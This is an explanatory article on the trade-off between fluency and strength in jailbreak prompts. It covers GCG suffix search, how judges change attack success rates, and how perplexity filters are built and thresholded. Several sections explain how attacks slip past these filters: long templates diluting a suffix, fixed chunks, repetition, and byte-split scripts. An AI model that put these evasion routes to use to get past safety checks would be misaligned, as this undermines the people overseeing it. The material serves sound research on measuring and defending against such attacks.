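# The trade-off between fluency and attack strength in adversarial prompts, and how readability is measured

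## What are adversarial prompts, and why does it matter how they read?

An adversarial prompt is an input that an attacker builds to make a language model produce output its developers trained it to refuse or avoid. People wrote the early ones by hand, often as stories or role-play. In 2023 researchers showed that a program could find them automatically, and the prompts it found were mostly gibberish, full of word fragments and stray punctuation. These prompts worked well, but a simple statistical filter can detect them. Researchers therefore ask how much less effective an attack becomes when the prompt has to read like ordinary language. The answer depends on how they measure attack success and readability, and both measures are less reliable than they seem.

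### Tokens, refusals and jailbreaks

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that the pieces can be as small as single letters, so a model can represent any string. A prompt therefore doesn't have to make sense for a model to process it.

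Language models learn from huge collections of web text, including a lot that their developers don't want them to repeat. Developers then train the models to refuse harmful requests. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes two common methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators pick the better of two answers, and developers fit a reward model to those choices and train the language model to earn a high reward. A chatbot trained this way will normally refuse to explain how to build a bomb. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse.

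### How automatic search arrived at gibberish

The best-known automatic method is greedy coordinate gradient search, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced. It leaves the harmful request as it is and appends a short string of tokens, the optimised suffix. The program does not search for a suffix that yields one particular harmful answer, since many different answers would do. It aims only at the opening of the reply: the model should begin by agreeing and restating the request. In symbols, the program tries to minimise

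$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{affirmative opening} \mid \text{request} + \text{suffix}).$$

The assumption is that a model that has started to comply will usually continue. Restating the request matters because a suffix that only changed the subject could also make the model say "sure".

The search starts from an arbitrary suffix. In each round, it uses the model's gradients (how small changes in the input would change the loss) to estimate which token swaps might lower the loss. The estimates are rough because tokens are discrete, so a swap is never a small change. The program therefore tests a sample of swaps on the model, keeps the best one, and repeats.

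This worked well on the open models of 2023. With a fresh suffix for each request, Zou and colleagues succeeded on 99% of 100 test requests against Vicuna-7B and 56% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. A single suffix optimised over 25 requests worked on 98% of 100 new requests against Vicuna and 84% against Llama 2.

These were white-box attacks, in which the attacker could inspect the target model's parameters and compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and read replies. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) adds a gray-box setting, where key parts of the system, such as the detector or the model's parameters, stay secret. GCG needs white-box access to run, but its suffixes often work on other models. Zou and colleagues optimised several suffixes on open models and tried them on commercial ones,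 counting an attack as successful if any suffix worked. The attacks succeeded on 86.6% of 388 requests with GPT-3.5 and 46.9% with GPT-4, but only 2.1% with Claude 2. These models are now several generations old.

The gibberish follows from the objective. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) points out that GCG's loss has no term for fluency, so a stray bracket scores as well as a verb if it lowers the loss by the same amount. Some suffixes are still partly readable. Zou and colleagues noticed one with a legible fragment telling the model, roughly, to restate the first sentence with an affirmative word in front. This instruction closely matches the search's objective, though nothing in the loss rewards plain English. They also found suffixes with much less structure, so this example is only an anecdote.

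### What counts as a success

Researchers usually measure an attack's strength by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which the attack obtains the unwanted output. A judge decides whether each attempt succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge as a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The judge only approximates the criterion researchers care about, and may do so poorly. The crudest judges count a response as a success if it contains no stock refusal phrases. Others are trained classifiers, language models with written scoring instructions, or people.

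The choice of scoring method can greatly change the measured attack success rate (ASR). In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its ASR was 96.0% under a keyword rule and 2.7% under a Qwen3 model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. When they checked 50 of the final responses from Vicuna, 31 had only translated the request back into English, without refusing or giving any harmful help.

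The same experiment included GCG and an attack in which a language model rewrites the request as a persuasive appeal, so it offers a first comparison of gibberish with natural wording. Pooling the counts that Nguyen and colleagues report for the three target models gives these rates:

| Judge | GCG suffix | Persuasive rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 66.0% | 62.0% |
| Trained classifier | 21.3% | 6.7% |
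| Qwen3 model judge | 26.7% | 52.7% |

Depending on the judge, GCG's gibberish prompts score slightly higher than the persuasive attack, much higher, or only half as high. The comparison was also uneven, because the persuasive attack had five rewritings per request to select from, while GCG had one final response.

Allowing more attempts inflates an ASR without making the attack any better. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. An attack that works one time in a hundred will work at least once in 90 attempts about 60% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 each plain request 100 times without a jailbreak, and the Qwen3 judge still marked at least one answer as successful for half of the requests.

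### Perplexity, and the filter built on it

The standard measure of how a text reads is perplexity. A scorer model, which may or may not be the target, goes through the text and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of that probability, and perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise. For a text *W* of *n* tokens,

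$$\text{PPL}(W) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \Pr(w_i \mid w_{<i})\right).$$

For example, if a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2, their surprises are about 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 1.61. These average 1.50, and the text's perplexity is the exponential of that average, about 4.5. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a toy language of three equally likely words, in which every text has a perplexity of 3. A perplexity of 4.5 thus means that the scorer's uncertainty at each step was, on average, about that of a choice among four or five equally likely tokens.

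Now let the last token be one that the scorer hardly expected at all, with a probability of 0.00001. Its surprise rises to 11.5 and the perplexity of the whole text rises to about 53. One odd token in four has multiplied the score by twelve, and a GCG suffix can consist almost entirely of odd tokens. (The result also depends on the scorer model and on how much ordinary text surrounds the odd part.)

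A perplexity filter blocks or flags any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated 1,407 GCG prompts and scored them with GPT-2, a small older model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. All exceeded 200 except some that still contained the search's starting string of exclamation marks, and Alon and Kamfonas did not count those as real attacks.

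They also scored 79 handwritten jailbreaks, which looked like ordinary text. Their best detector, which combined perplexity with prompt length, caught 96% of the machine-made prompts in its test set and none of the 23 handwritten ones.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) confirmed that blind spot on a larger scale. It ran a perplexity filter over 3,000 records of attacks in fluent language, and the filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, although 346 of the attacks had succeeded. Attacks in natural language also still work on recent commercial models, though not often. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an attempt as a success only if at least four of five judges ruled the output harmful. Its strongest method, a tree search that keeps the most promising prompts and refines them, succeeded in 8.52% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and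 5.02% against Claude Fable 5. These rates are per attempt, so they can't be compared with the per-request rates above.

### Who cares how a prompt reads?

How adversarial prompts read matters most obviously to a defender who filters them. If effective attacks have to be gibberish, a perplexity check that takes little compute removes most of the danger. If attacks can be fluent without losing much strength, the check mainly stops attackers who have not adapted. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) calls perplexity a de facto constraint on attacks for this reason.

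A human reviewer who goes through flagged conversations will notice a string of junk at once, and may well pass over a polite paragraph.

Evaluators care how prompts read for a different reason. They often want to know how a model will respond to the prompts that real users send. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of a success probability under a stated threat model, which includes who is attacking and with what resources. A success rate for machine-made suffixes is weak evidence of what people typing in English would achieve. It may also fail to measure how well refusal training does its intended job, since Zou and colleagues observed that most of this training was aimed at "natural" attacks, in which people try to trick the model by hand.

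Research on attacks against image classifiers usually requires the altered image to look normal to a person. Jain and colleagues see no reason to apply that rule to language models, because "LLM inputs are not checked by humans". They would limit the attacker's computing budget instead, and they allowed 513,000 model evaluations in their own tests. In their view, fluency matters only when a prompt has to pass a filter that checks for it.

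That argument seems right for a private chat with a model, but it is less convincing when the adversarial text arrives in a document. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) studies attacks hidden in emails that a model retrieves, and the person who received the email may also open it, as emails usually have a human recipient. In those tests, too, a perplexity filter worked very well against an attack that produced uninterpretable tokens and poorly against one whose prompts a person could follow. The argument also doesn't address the evaluator's reason for caring about readability, which has nothing to do with hiding.

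### Fluency, readability and naturalness

The literature on adversarial prompts tends to conflate fluency, readability and naturalness. Here, fluency means how predictable a text is to a language model, as measured by perplexity. Readability means how easily a person can read and understand the text, and naturalness means how far it could pass for something an ordinary user would write. Fluency matters for filters, readability for reviewers, and naturalness for evaluators.

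Many papers measure perplexity but report the result as readability, fluency or naturalness. Yi and colleagues introduce perplexity as a metric of both readability and fluency. *One Leak Away* (2025) treats low perplexity as a sign of "linguistic naturalness", and *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) calls its prompts more "human-readable" because their average perplexity is 23.62.

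In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), GPT-2 gives the sentence "This film is good" a perplexity of 136.60. Misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises it to 1,044.97, which is in the range of a GCG prompt. Any reader understands the misspelled sentence, and users often make such typos, so it is readable and natural but not fluent. Alon and Kamfonas also found, in real data, that some harmless prompts scored as high as the attacks or far higher, especially very short prompts and those with code, mathematics or languages other than English. A prompt can also be fluent and readable without being natural. A long science-fiction scenario with a forbidden question hidden in its fifth layer is good English, but few ordinary users would write one.

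Only experiments can settle whether restricting the search to natural text weakens attacks, and by how much. The set of all token strings includes every natural sentence, so the best string is at least as strong an attack as the best sentence. But no search finds the best string, and GCG does not optimise success directly. It optimises the probability of an agreeable opening on its source models, the ones it can inspect. When Zou and colleagues tracked one long run, success against black-box models rose during the first half and then began to fall, even though the loss on the source models had not gone back up. A suffix can fit its source models too closely, so requiring real sentences might weaken attacks less than the theory suggests, or even strengthen them. Experiments that test this have to hold the requests, the number of attempts and the judge fixed while the wording changes.

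## How is a prompt's perplexity calculated, and what changes the number?

The formula for perplexity leaves the researcher to choose the scorer model, which part of the prompt to score, whether to average over all of it or use only its least predictable stretch, and whether to count in tokens or characters. These choices can change a single prompt's score by a factor of a thousand. Along with the filter's threshold, they often determine whether it catches an attack.

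### Which model does the scoring?

The target model can score a prompt itself, which gives the prompt's *self-perplexity*. This is convenient for the company running the target, since the model has to process every prompt anyway. But scores from different targets are not comparable, as *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* points out, and outsiders often cannot see a commercial model's token probabilities. Many researchers therefore use one fixed model to score all prompts.

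GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a common choice of model for calculating perplexity. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*, describe using it as standard practice. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker's instructions override those of an application's developer. Measured with GPT-2, handwritten injections had a perplexity of 98.90, and injections from an adapted GCG search had a perplexity of 17,464. Commercial software also uses GPT-2. According to NVIDIA's documentation, *Jailbreak Protection*, the perplexity checks in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding safety checks to chatbots, run on a larger version of GPT-2. Even this version is small enough to need little compute. In NVIDIA's tests, the checks took an average of 115 milliseconds with a graphics processor and about two seconds without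 one.

The choice of scorer greatly affects the perplexity of gibberish but has little effect on that of ordinary text. *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks that make a model produce extremely long answers, which wastes computing power but does no other harm. An earlier version of these attacks turned random numbers into tokens without regard for language, producing strings of rare characters from Hangul, Arabic and other scripts. Al-Lawati and colleagues replaced that step with a language model that turns random numbers into rough English, full of invented names and broken-off sentences. They then scored both kinds of prompt with the target model and with a fixed reference scorer, Llama-3.1-8B.

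On the rough English, the two scorers never differed by more than 0.3 for the seven targets that could be scored both ways. On the gibberish, they sometimes agreed and sometimes differed enormously. For the gibberish prompts that worked on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the median perplexity was 6.8 million with the target as scorer and 24,000 with the reference scorer. (These figures are per character, a measure explained below.) The scorers differed this much even though the two models are closely related, since DeepSeek built its model by further training Llama-3.1-8B. The cause is probably that training gives a model plenty of evidence about ordinary text but almost none about which of two absurd continuations is less likely. A reported perplexity in the thousands or millions therefore means only that the text is very strange, and the exact figure depends heavily on the scorer.

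Start markers and chat formatting also affect the result. The first token of a prompt has nothing before it, so the scorer can give it a probability only if a marker comes first. Al-Lawati and colleagues added a start-of-text marker wherever the scorer had one, and they left out the chat formatting that normally surrounds a prompt. Such details have little effect in a long document, but in a prompt of 20 tokens the first token makes up a twentieth of the average. The next few tokens are also hard to predict because they have so little context, which is one reason short, harmless prompts often get high scores.

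### How ordinary text hides a strange suffix

Suppose a prompt consists of *N* tokens with perplexity *A*, followed by *n* tokens with perplexity *B*. Because perplexity is the exponential of an average, the perplexity of the whole prompt is a geometric mean, weighted by length:

$$\text{PPL} = A^{\frac{N}{N+n}} \cdot B^{\frac{n}{N+n}}.$$

Suppose a 500-token template has a perplexity of 10, which is very fluent, and a 25-token suffix has a perplexity of 10,000. The average surprise per token is 2.30 in the template and 9.21 in the suffix. Across all 525 tokens the average is 2.63, and the exponential of that gives a perplexity of about 14, so the whole prompt looks almost as fluent as the template alone. If the same suffix follows a 25-token request with a perplexity of 10, the whole prompt's perplexity is about 316.

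Scoring only the suffix would avoid this dilution and give a perplexity of 10,000, but a defender doesn't know where a suffix begins or whether there is one. The researchers who built the attack do know, so they can report either figure. A suffix perplexity from one paper is not comparable to a whole-prompt perplexity from another, even with the same scorer.

### Windows

Windowed perplexity deals with dilution by scoring short stretches of the prompt separately. Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *LatentBreak*, use a version that moves along the prompt one token at a time and keeps the highest score. For a prompt *p* of *T* tokens and a window of *W* tokens,

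$$\text{MaxPPL}_W(p) = \max_{0 \le t \le T-W} \exp\left(-\frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=0}^{W-1}\log \Pr(p_{t+i} \mid p_{<t+i})\right).$$

In the example above, a window of 10 tokens that lies entirely inside the suffix has a perplexity of about 10,000, however long the template is. Text added after the suffix can't lower the maximum, because it doesn't change the earlier tokens or their probabilities.

This works reliably only if the window slides. Mura and colleagues criticise an earlier filter by Jain and colleagues for cutting the prompt into fixed chunks. If 10 strange tokens are split evenly between two chunks of 10, each chunk also contains five ordinary tokens. With the numbers above, both chunks score only 316, while a sliding window would score 10,000 when it covered all 10 strange tokens.

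If the window is much longer than the strange passage, the ordinary text around the passage dilutes its effect on the score again. If the window is very short, every unusual surname or typing error can raise the score, and a window of one token would score the prompt only by its least expected token. The highest window perplexity also tends to rise with prompt length, because a longer prompt has more windows and so more chances of containing an odd one.

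The term "sliding window" can also describe a way to process inputs too long for the model to read at once. NVIDIA's code reference for NeMo Guardrails, *nemoguardrails.library.jailbreak_detection.heuristics.checks*, describes its perplexity function as a sliding-window one. GPT-2 can read only 1,024 tokens at a time, so the windows there seem to be for covering long inputs rather than finding the passage with the highest perplexity.

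### Three detectors on the same attacks

Mura and colleagues compared three ways of building a perplexity filter. The first averages over the whole prompt, with the target model as scorer. The other two take the maximum over sliding windows of 10 tokens, one with the target model as scorer and the other with a separate model. They tested each filter on 159 harmful requests from the standard HarmBench collection, against 13 target models. They set each threshold so that the filter wrongly flagged 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts. An attack counted as successful only if it passed the filter and obtained the harmful answer.

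Two of the attacks they tested produce much longer prompts than GCG does. The Simple Adaptive Attack (SAA) puts a suffix of about 25 tokens together with a long fixed template. AutoDAN evolves long handwritten jailbreaks into new variants and adds no gibberish. Against Vicuna-13B, the average prompt was about 41 tokens long for GCG, 545 for SAA and 951 for AutoDAN. The attack success rates (ASR) against that model were as follows:

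| Filter | GCG | SAA | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 84.9% | 89.3% |
| Whole-prompt average, target as scorer | 0.0% | 84.9% | 89.3% |
| Window maximum, target as scorer | 0.0% | 66.0% | 89.3% |
| Window maximum, best separate scorer | 0.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

Filtering by the whole prompt's average perplexity stopped GCG but missed the long templates of SAA and AutoDAN, whose ASR did not fall by even 0.1 points on any of the 13 targets. The filter missed SAA because of the dilution described above. SAA's suffix is as strange as GCG's, but it has more ordinary text around it.

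Scoring perplexity in windows exposed the SAA suffix, but only with some scoring models. When each target scored its own prompts, SAA's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 88.0% to zero on Mistral-7B but stayed at 82.4% on Qwen-7B. Mura and colleagues then used each of the 13 models in turn to score the prompts for all targets. With Llama-3-8B as the scorer, GCG's mean ASR after filtering was 0.0%. The Gemma-7B filter stopped practically nothing, leaving GCG's mean ASR at 30.7%, the same as its mean across the 13 targets without a filter.

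The filter missed GCG's suffixes, which perplexity filters are designed to catch, because of how its threshold was set. If it flags 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts and still lets the suffixes through, about three harmless prompts must contain stretches with higher perplexity under Gemma than a GCG suffix. When Gemma instead scored its own prompts by average perplexity over the whole prompt, it blocked all the GCG attacks that had worked on it. But it also blocked every plain harmful request that had worked without an attack, though these were ordinary English sentences of about 17 tokens. It was probably responding to short length as much as to gibberish.

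The best separate scorer was a version of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had retrained to interrupt its internal processing when it heads towards a harmful answer. It lowered AutoDAN's mean ASR from 29.1% to zero, while the ordinary Llama-3-8B lowered it only to 25.9%. Similarly, the ordinary Mistral-7B caught no AutoDAN prompts but caught nearly all of them after the same retraining.

Mura and colleagues attribute AutoDAN's detection to local spikes of high perplexity in its long templates. But the templates are readable English, and the ordinary scorers found few such spikes. In one example with the same request, the retrained Llama gave an AutoDAN prompt a maximum perplexity of 1,280,166 and a GCG prompt only 323,677. A sensible measure of fluency would rank the AutoDAN prompt as more fluent. It seems more likely that the retraining makes the model bad at predicting any text that resembles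 a jailbreak. If so, this filter detects jailbreaks well but no longer measures fluency.

### Tokens or characters?

Perplexity per token depends on how the scorer's tokenizer cuts up the text. Suppose two models assign an 80-character sentence the same total surprise of 60. If the first model's tokenizer divides the sentence into 20 tokens, the perplexity is about 20. If the second model's tokenizer needs only 15, it is about 55, although both models find the sentence equally likely. Dividing by the number of characters removes this difference, and both models then give about 2.1. Al-Lawati and colleagues use this character-level perplexity. For a text *x* of *N* characters to which the scorer assigns the probability *p(x)*,

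$$\text{PPL}_{\text{char}}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\log p(x)\right).$$

They measured perplexity per character mainly because of rare scripts. A tokenizer has no single token for many rare characters, so it splits them into several bytes, the small units in which computers store text. The first byte may be very hard to predict, but the others are easy to guess once it is known. Suppose a character takes three bytes with probabilities of 0.00001, 0.5 and 0.5. The two easy bytes lower the average, so the perplexity is only 74 per token, compared with 400,000 per character.

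This effect is large enough to reverse a comparison. For the prompts that worked on GPT-5.4, the reference scorer's median perplexity per token was 40 for the rare-script gibberish and 261 for the rough English, which would make the gibberish far more fluent. Per character, the medians were 35,000 for the gibberish and 4.1 for the English. Perplexity per token also ranked the two kinds of prompt in the wrong order for the other four targets where Al-Lawati and colleagues report both.

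Character-level scores are much smaller than the familiar ones, and small differences between them matter. Real user prompts had a median of 1.9 and the rough English had a median of 3.6, which means the rough English was twice as surprising per character.

This measure is also biased, because it gives lower scores to gibberish made of long, common word pieces, where the surprise of each piece is spread over many letters. Al-Lawati and colleagues also tested an attack that produced mostly this kind of gibberish. Its median scores were only 20 to 28, although its prompts were about as unreadable as the rare-script ones, which scored at least 3,000. The amount of information per character also varies between writing systems. One Chinese character can be a whole word, so ordinary Chinese should score higher per character than ordinary English, and a threshold set on English would not suit it.

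### Counting pairs of tokens

All the measures so far need a neural network to score the prompt, but N-gram perplexity uses counts from a large collection of text. An N-gram is a sequence of *N* tokens. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* uses pairs, or bigrams, counted in about a trillion tokens from Dolma, a public collection that includes web pages, books, Reddit posts, scientific papers and computer code. A token's probability is the number of times it followed the previous token in that text, divided by the number of times the previous token appeared.

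A pair that never occurred would have a probability of zero and an infinite perplexity. To avoid this, the method adds one to the count of every possible pair, a technique known as Laplace or add-one smoothing. If *C* stands for a count and *V* for the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the smoothed probability is

$$P(w_i \mid w_{i-1}) = \frac{C(w_{i-1}, w_i) + 1}{C(w_{i-1}) + V}.$$

The filter slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt. Eight tokens contain seven pairs, so the perplexity of a window is

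$$\text{PPL}_2 = \left(\prod_{i=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_i \mid w_{i-1})}\right)^{1/7}.$$

A prompt passes if all its windows score below 38,276. The researchers chose this threshold because 99.9% of windows from ordinary text in Dolma score below it. None of the 95 GCG suffixes they tested passed.

The threshold is high enough that a window can pass even when most of its pairs are unseen. Suppose common pairs have a probability of 0.01 and unseen pairs have a probability of one in a million. A window with four unseen pairs and three common ones has a perplexity of about 19,300 and passes, while one with five unseen pairs and two common ones has a perplexity of about 72,000 and fails.

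The bigram score uses counts of pairs and does not depend on any particular language model, so it can be used to compare attacks on different targets. Looking up counts is fast and needs no graphics processor. Anyone can also see which pairs made a score high and whether they are typical of, say, Reddit or program code. A neural scorer's output can't be explained this way, and attackers may be able to fool the scorer with optimised inputs. On ordinary text, the bigram score rises and falls with Llama 2's perplexity.

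The measure only looks at neighbouring tokens. A string in which every pair is common can still be nonsense, and an attacker who knows the rule can search for such strings. When the researchers tried sequences of up to six tokens, the filter got worse. Most long sequences never occur even in a huge collection, so ordinary text also contains many unseen ones. The threshold then has to rise to let ordinary text through, which also lets through more gibberish.

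The method also works unevenly across languages. When the researchers translated 300 HarmBench requests, the filter rejected 68.7% of them in Finnish, 60.3% in Hungarian, 37.7% in French, 29.0% in German and 26.3% in Spanish, compared with only one of the 300 in English. A filter that blocks more than a quarter of Spanish requests would be unusable in Spain, although the researchers describe the rates for languages with simple word forms as relatively low.

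The results for Korean and Chinese are even stranger, because the filter rejected nothing although Dolma is officially an English collection. The researchers suggest that Dolma contains some text in other languages. Another likely cause is the byte problem that Al-Lawati and colleagues describe. The filter uses Llama 2's tokenizer, which splits many Korean and Chinese characters into bytes, and byte pairs within a character are easy to predict. If so, the zero rejections don't show that the filter handles Korean well, since it might let Korean gibberish through just as easily.

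### Where to set the threshold

The simplest threshold is a fixed round number, such as 150 or 1,000, but it makes sense only for a particular scorer and way of scoring. When GPT-2 scores whole prompts, a limit of 150 would barely admit the sentence "This film is good" and would block it if it had one typo. A limit of 1,000 would let through about a tenth of the GCG prompts in Alon and Kamfonas's collection. With the bigram measure, either limit would block a lot of ordinary text.

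Another method is to set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a reference set of ordinary prompts. The filter then flags nothing in that set, but a single odd prompt determines the threshold, and adding more prompts can only raise it.

NVIDIA instead used attack prompts to set its threshold. One of the two checks in NeMo Guardrails scores the beginning and the end of a prompt separately if the prompt has more than 20 words. The default threshold, 1,845.65, is the second-lowest score among 50 GCG prompts. NVIDIA reports that the check catches 49 of the 50, but that result follows from how the company chose the threshold and does not predict how the check would do on new attacks. The false-positive rate of 0.04% is more informative because it comes from harmless prompts that were not used to set the threshold.

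NVIDIA's other check divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values, so it flags prompts that are long and fluent, as many handwritten jailbreaks are. A prompt with a length of 3,000 and a perplexity of 30 scores 100, which is above the default threshold of 89.79, while a GCG prompt with a length of 200 and a perplexity of 1,000 scores 0.2. The threshold is the mean score for a collection of known jailbreaks. At that setting, the check finds 31.19% of them and wrongly flags 7.44% of harmless prompts, many of which resemble the long instructions that developers write for chatbots. NVIDIA warns that both checks are meant for English and will flag far more harmless text in other languages and in code.

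Researchers now often choose a false-positive rate first and derive the threshold from it, which at least makes filters with different scorers comparable. In practice the rate has to be very low, because a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would wrongly block 5,000 of them at 0.5%. But such low rates are hard to measure. In the experiment by Mura and colleagues, 0.5% of 600 prompts is three prompts, so a few unusual texts in the sample could have changed the threshold substantially.

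With sliding windows, the rate also depends on whether it counts windows or whole prompts. The bigram threshold lets 99.9% of ordinary windows pass, but a prompt of 30 tokens has 23 windows and one of 500 tokens has 493. If windows were independent, about 2% of the short prompts and 39% of the long ones would contain at least one window above the threshold. Neighbouring windows overlap, so the true rates must be lower. The researchers found that about 99.9% of the ordinary prompts in a separate collection passed, but those prompts averaged only 30 tokens.

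Al-Lawati and colleagues calibrated their filter on 735 human-written prompts from OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project. They matched the word counts of these prompts to those of the machine-made ones so that length alone would not separate the two groups. The filter used character-level perplexity, computed with Llama-3.1-8B. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged all 805 gibberish prompts and 67.9% of the 293 prompts in rough English. At 5%, it flagged 94.2% of the prompts in rough English.

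The change from gibberish to rough English cut the perplexity by a factor of about 10,000, but a carefully calibrated filter still caught two thirds of the prompts. A large drop in perplexity is therefore weak evidence that an attack will pass as ordinary text. Whether it passes depends on how its perplexity compares with that of real prompts of similar length. Nothing in this attack required low perplexity, though, and a small model wrote the text freely, so an attacker who optimised against the filter could probably get more prompts through.

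## When does low perplexity fail to mean readable text?

A search that rewards low perplexity will usually find text with low perplexity, but people may not understand it, because language models can easily predict several kinds of nonsense. Good writing can also get a high perplexity because it is short, says something unusual or is in a language the model predicts poorly.

### Nonsense with a perplexity of 17.6

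Thompson and Sklar (2024), in *FLRT*, searched for prompts that would jailbreak a model and also read like human writing. Their search penalized high perplexity, at first measured only with the target model. One resulting prompt had a perplexity of 17.6 under Llama-2-7B, which ordinary prose might also have, but the paper presents it as an example of text that looks like nonsense to a person. The search had repeated single tokens or short phrases many times and found strange strings to which Llama 2 happened to assign high probability.

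Repetition lowers perplexity because a language model predicts each token from everything before it. In real text, a name or phrase that has just appeared is more likely than usual to appear again, and after several copies in a row, another copy is the most likely continuation. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this effect with a model trained on Wikipedia articles. They took sets of 1,000 sentences, repeated each sentence 100 times and tracked the probability of its tokens. By the second copy, over 90% of the tokens were more probable than in the first, and the probabilities kept rising until they levelled off. The same happened with sequences of randomly chosen tokens, although the probabilities rose faster for real sentences.

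Even gibberish can therefore get a low score if it repeats itself. Suppose a string of ten tokens has a perplexity of 10,000, or an average surprise of 9.21. If the tokens in the next 19 copies have an average surprise of only 0.5, the average over all 20 copies is 0.94 and the perplexity is about 2.5. A sliding window would still catch the first copy. But if the text is a common word repeated, even the first copy isn't surprising, and no window will have a high score.

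Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, scored 2,786 passages from well-written Wikipedia articles with a large version of GPT-2, then repeated the last ten tokens of each passage twelve times. This made the text worse, but average perplexity fell from 412 to 4.8. A few extreme scores inflate the first average, but perplexity fell for every passage even with only three repeats. Newer models have the same tendency, and *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) describes repetition as frequent even in the most recent ones.

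### Blind spots and patches of language

The strange strings that Llama 2 rated as likely have a different cause. A scorer learns its probabilities from real text and extrapolates to everything else, so it will give some meaningless strings far too high a probability. Random prompts would rarely run into these errors, but a search tends to select them because it tries a huge number of candidates and keeps those that score well.

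A better scorer would probably have blind spots too. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for a wide class of language models. If such a model can correctly and confidently copy a long enough sequence, there is another sequence that it copies wrongly with almost equally low perplexity. In their example, the model correctly copies a long row of zeros but gets the last digit wrong when it is changed to a one. The longer the row, the less this error raises the perplexity. The proof is about wrong predictions rather than unreadable prose, so it supports the point only by analogy.

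When Thompson and Sklar started long searches from random tokens, one of the resulting prompts had sections in English, French and Japanese, with scattered words from other languages. They compare the process to crystallisation. If a few French words happen to appear together, the tokens that fit best beside them are also French, so the patch grows until it meets a patch of another language.

Only the borders between patches are surprising, and they hardly affect the average. A 200-token prompt with an average surprise of 3 has a perplexity of about 20, and raising the surprise of three border tokens to 12 increases it to only 23. Thompson and Sklar avoided the problem by starting from an empty prompt or from one that a person had written.

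A scorer trained on only one language might also help. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) calculated perplexity with a model of five-token sequences trained on English novels, out of concern that large models' training on a mixture of languages, slang and program code distorts their scores for English. Such a scorer should assign high perplexity to a passage of French from beginning to end.

### Two remedies

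One of Thompson and Sklar's two changes to their measure of fluency was to average the surprise over several scorer models, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of their perplexities. If one model gives a string a perplexity of 10 and two others give it 5,000, the combined score is about 630. Experiments by Al-Lawati and colleagues showed that scorers often give the same gibberish very different perplexities, so a string that one model wrongly scores as fluent is unlikely to score well on the others. Models trained on similar text may share some of these errors, though.

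Averaging can't solve the problem of repetition, because all the models find repeated text easy to predict. Thompson and Sklar therefore added a separate penalty. For a prompt of *M* tokens in which token *v* occurs *n<sub>v</sub>* times, it is

$$L_{\text{rep}} = \frac{C}{M}\sum_{v}(n_v - 1)^{1.5},$$

where the sum covers every distinct token in the prompt and *C* sets the strength. Leaving aside the factor *C*/*M*, a token that occurs twice adds 1, one that occurs three times adds 2.8, and one that occurs eleven times adds 31.6. The exponent makes each further repeat cost more than the last. Ten different words that each occur twice add only 10 in total, so the formula tolerates scattered repeats and punishes loops. The strength has to be high enough that the search can't gain more from a repeat, through lower perplexity, than it loses through the penalty.

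The formula does not depend on where the repeats are or which token is repeated. If "the" occurs 15 times in a long English paragraph, it adds 52, as much as 15 copies of "the" in a row. Thompson and Sklar acknowledge that the penalty is too hard on common words such as "the" and "a", and suggest correcting for how often each token normally occurs.

It is unclear how much the remedies improved readability. Thompson and Sklar call human or language-model ratings the gold standard, but they considered both too expensive and collected neither. Their best-known result, a 96% success rate on Llama 2 at a perplexity of about 33, came from runs that used neither remedy, and the prompts contained frequent repeats.

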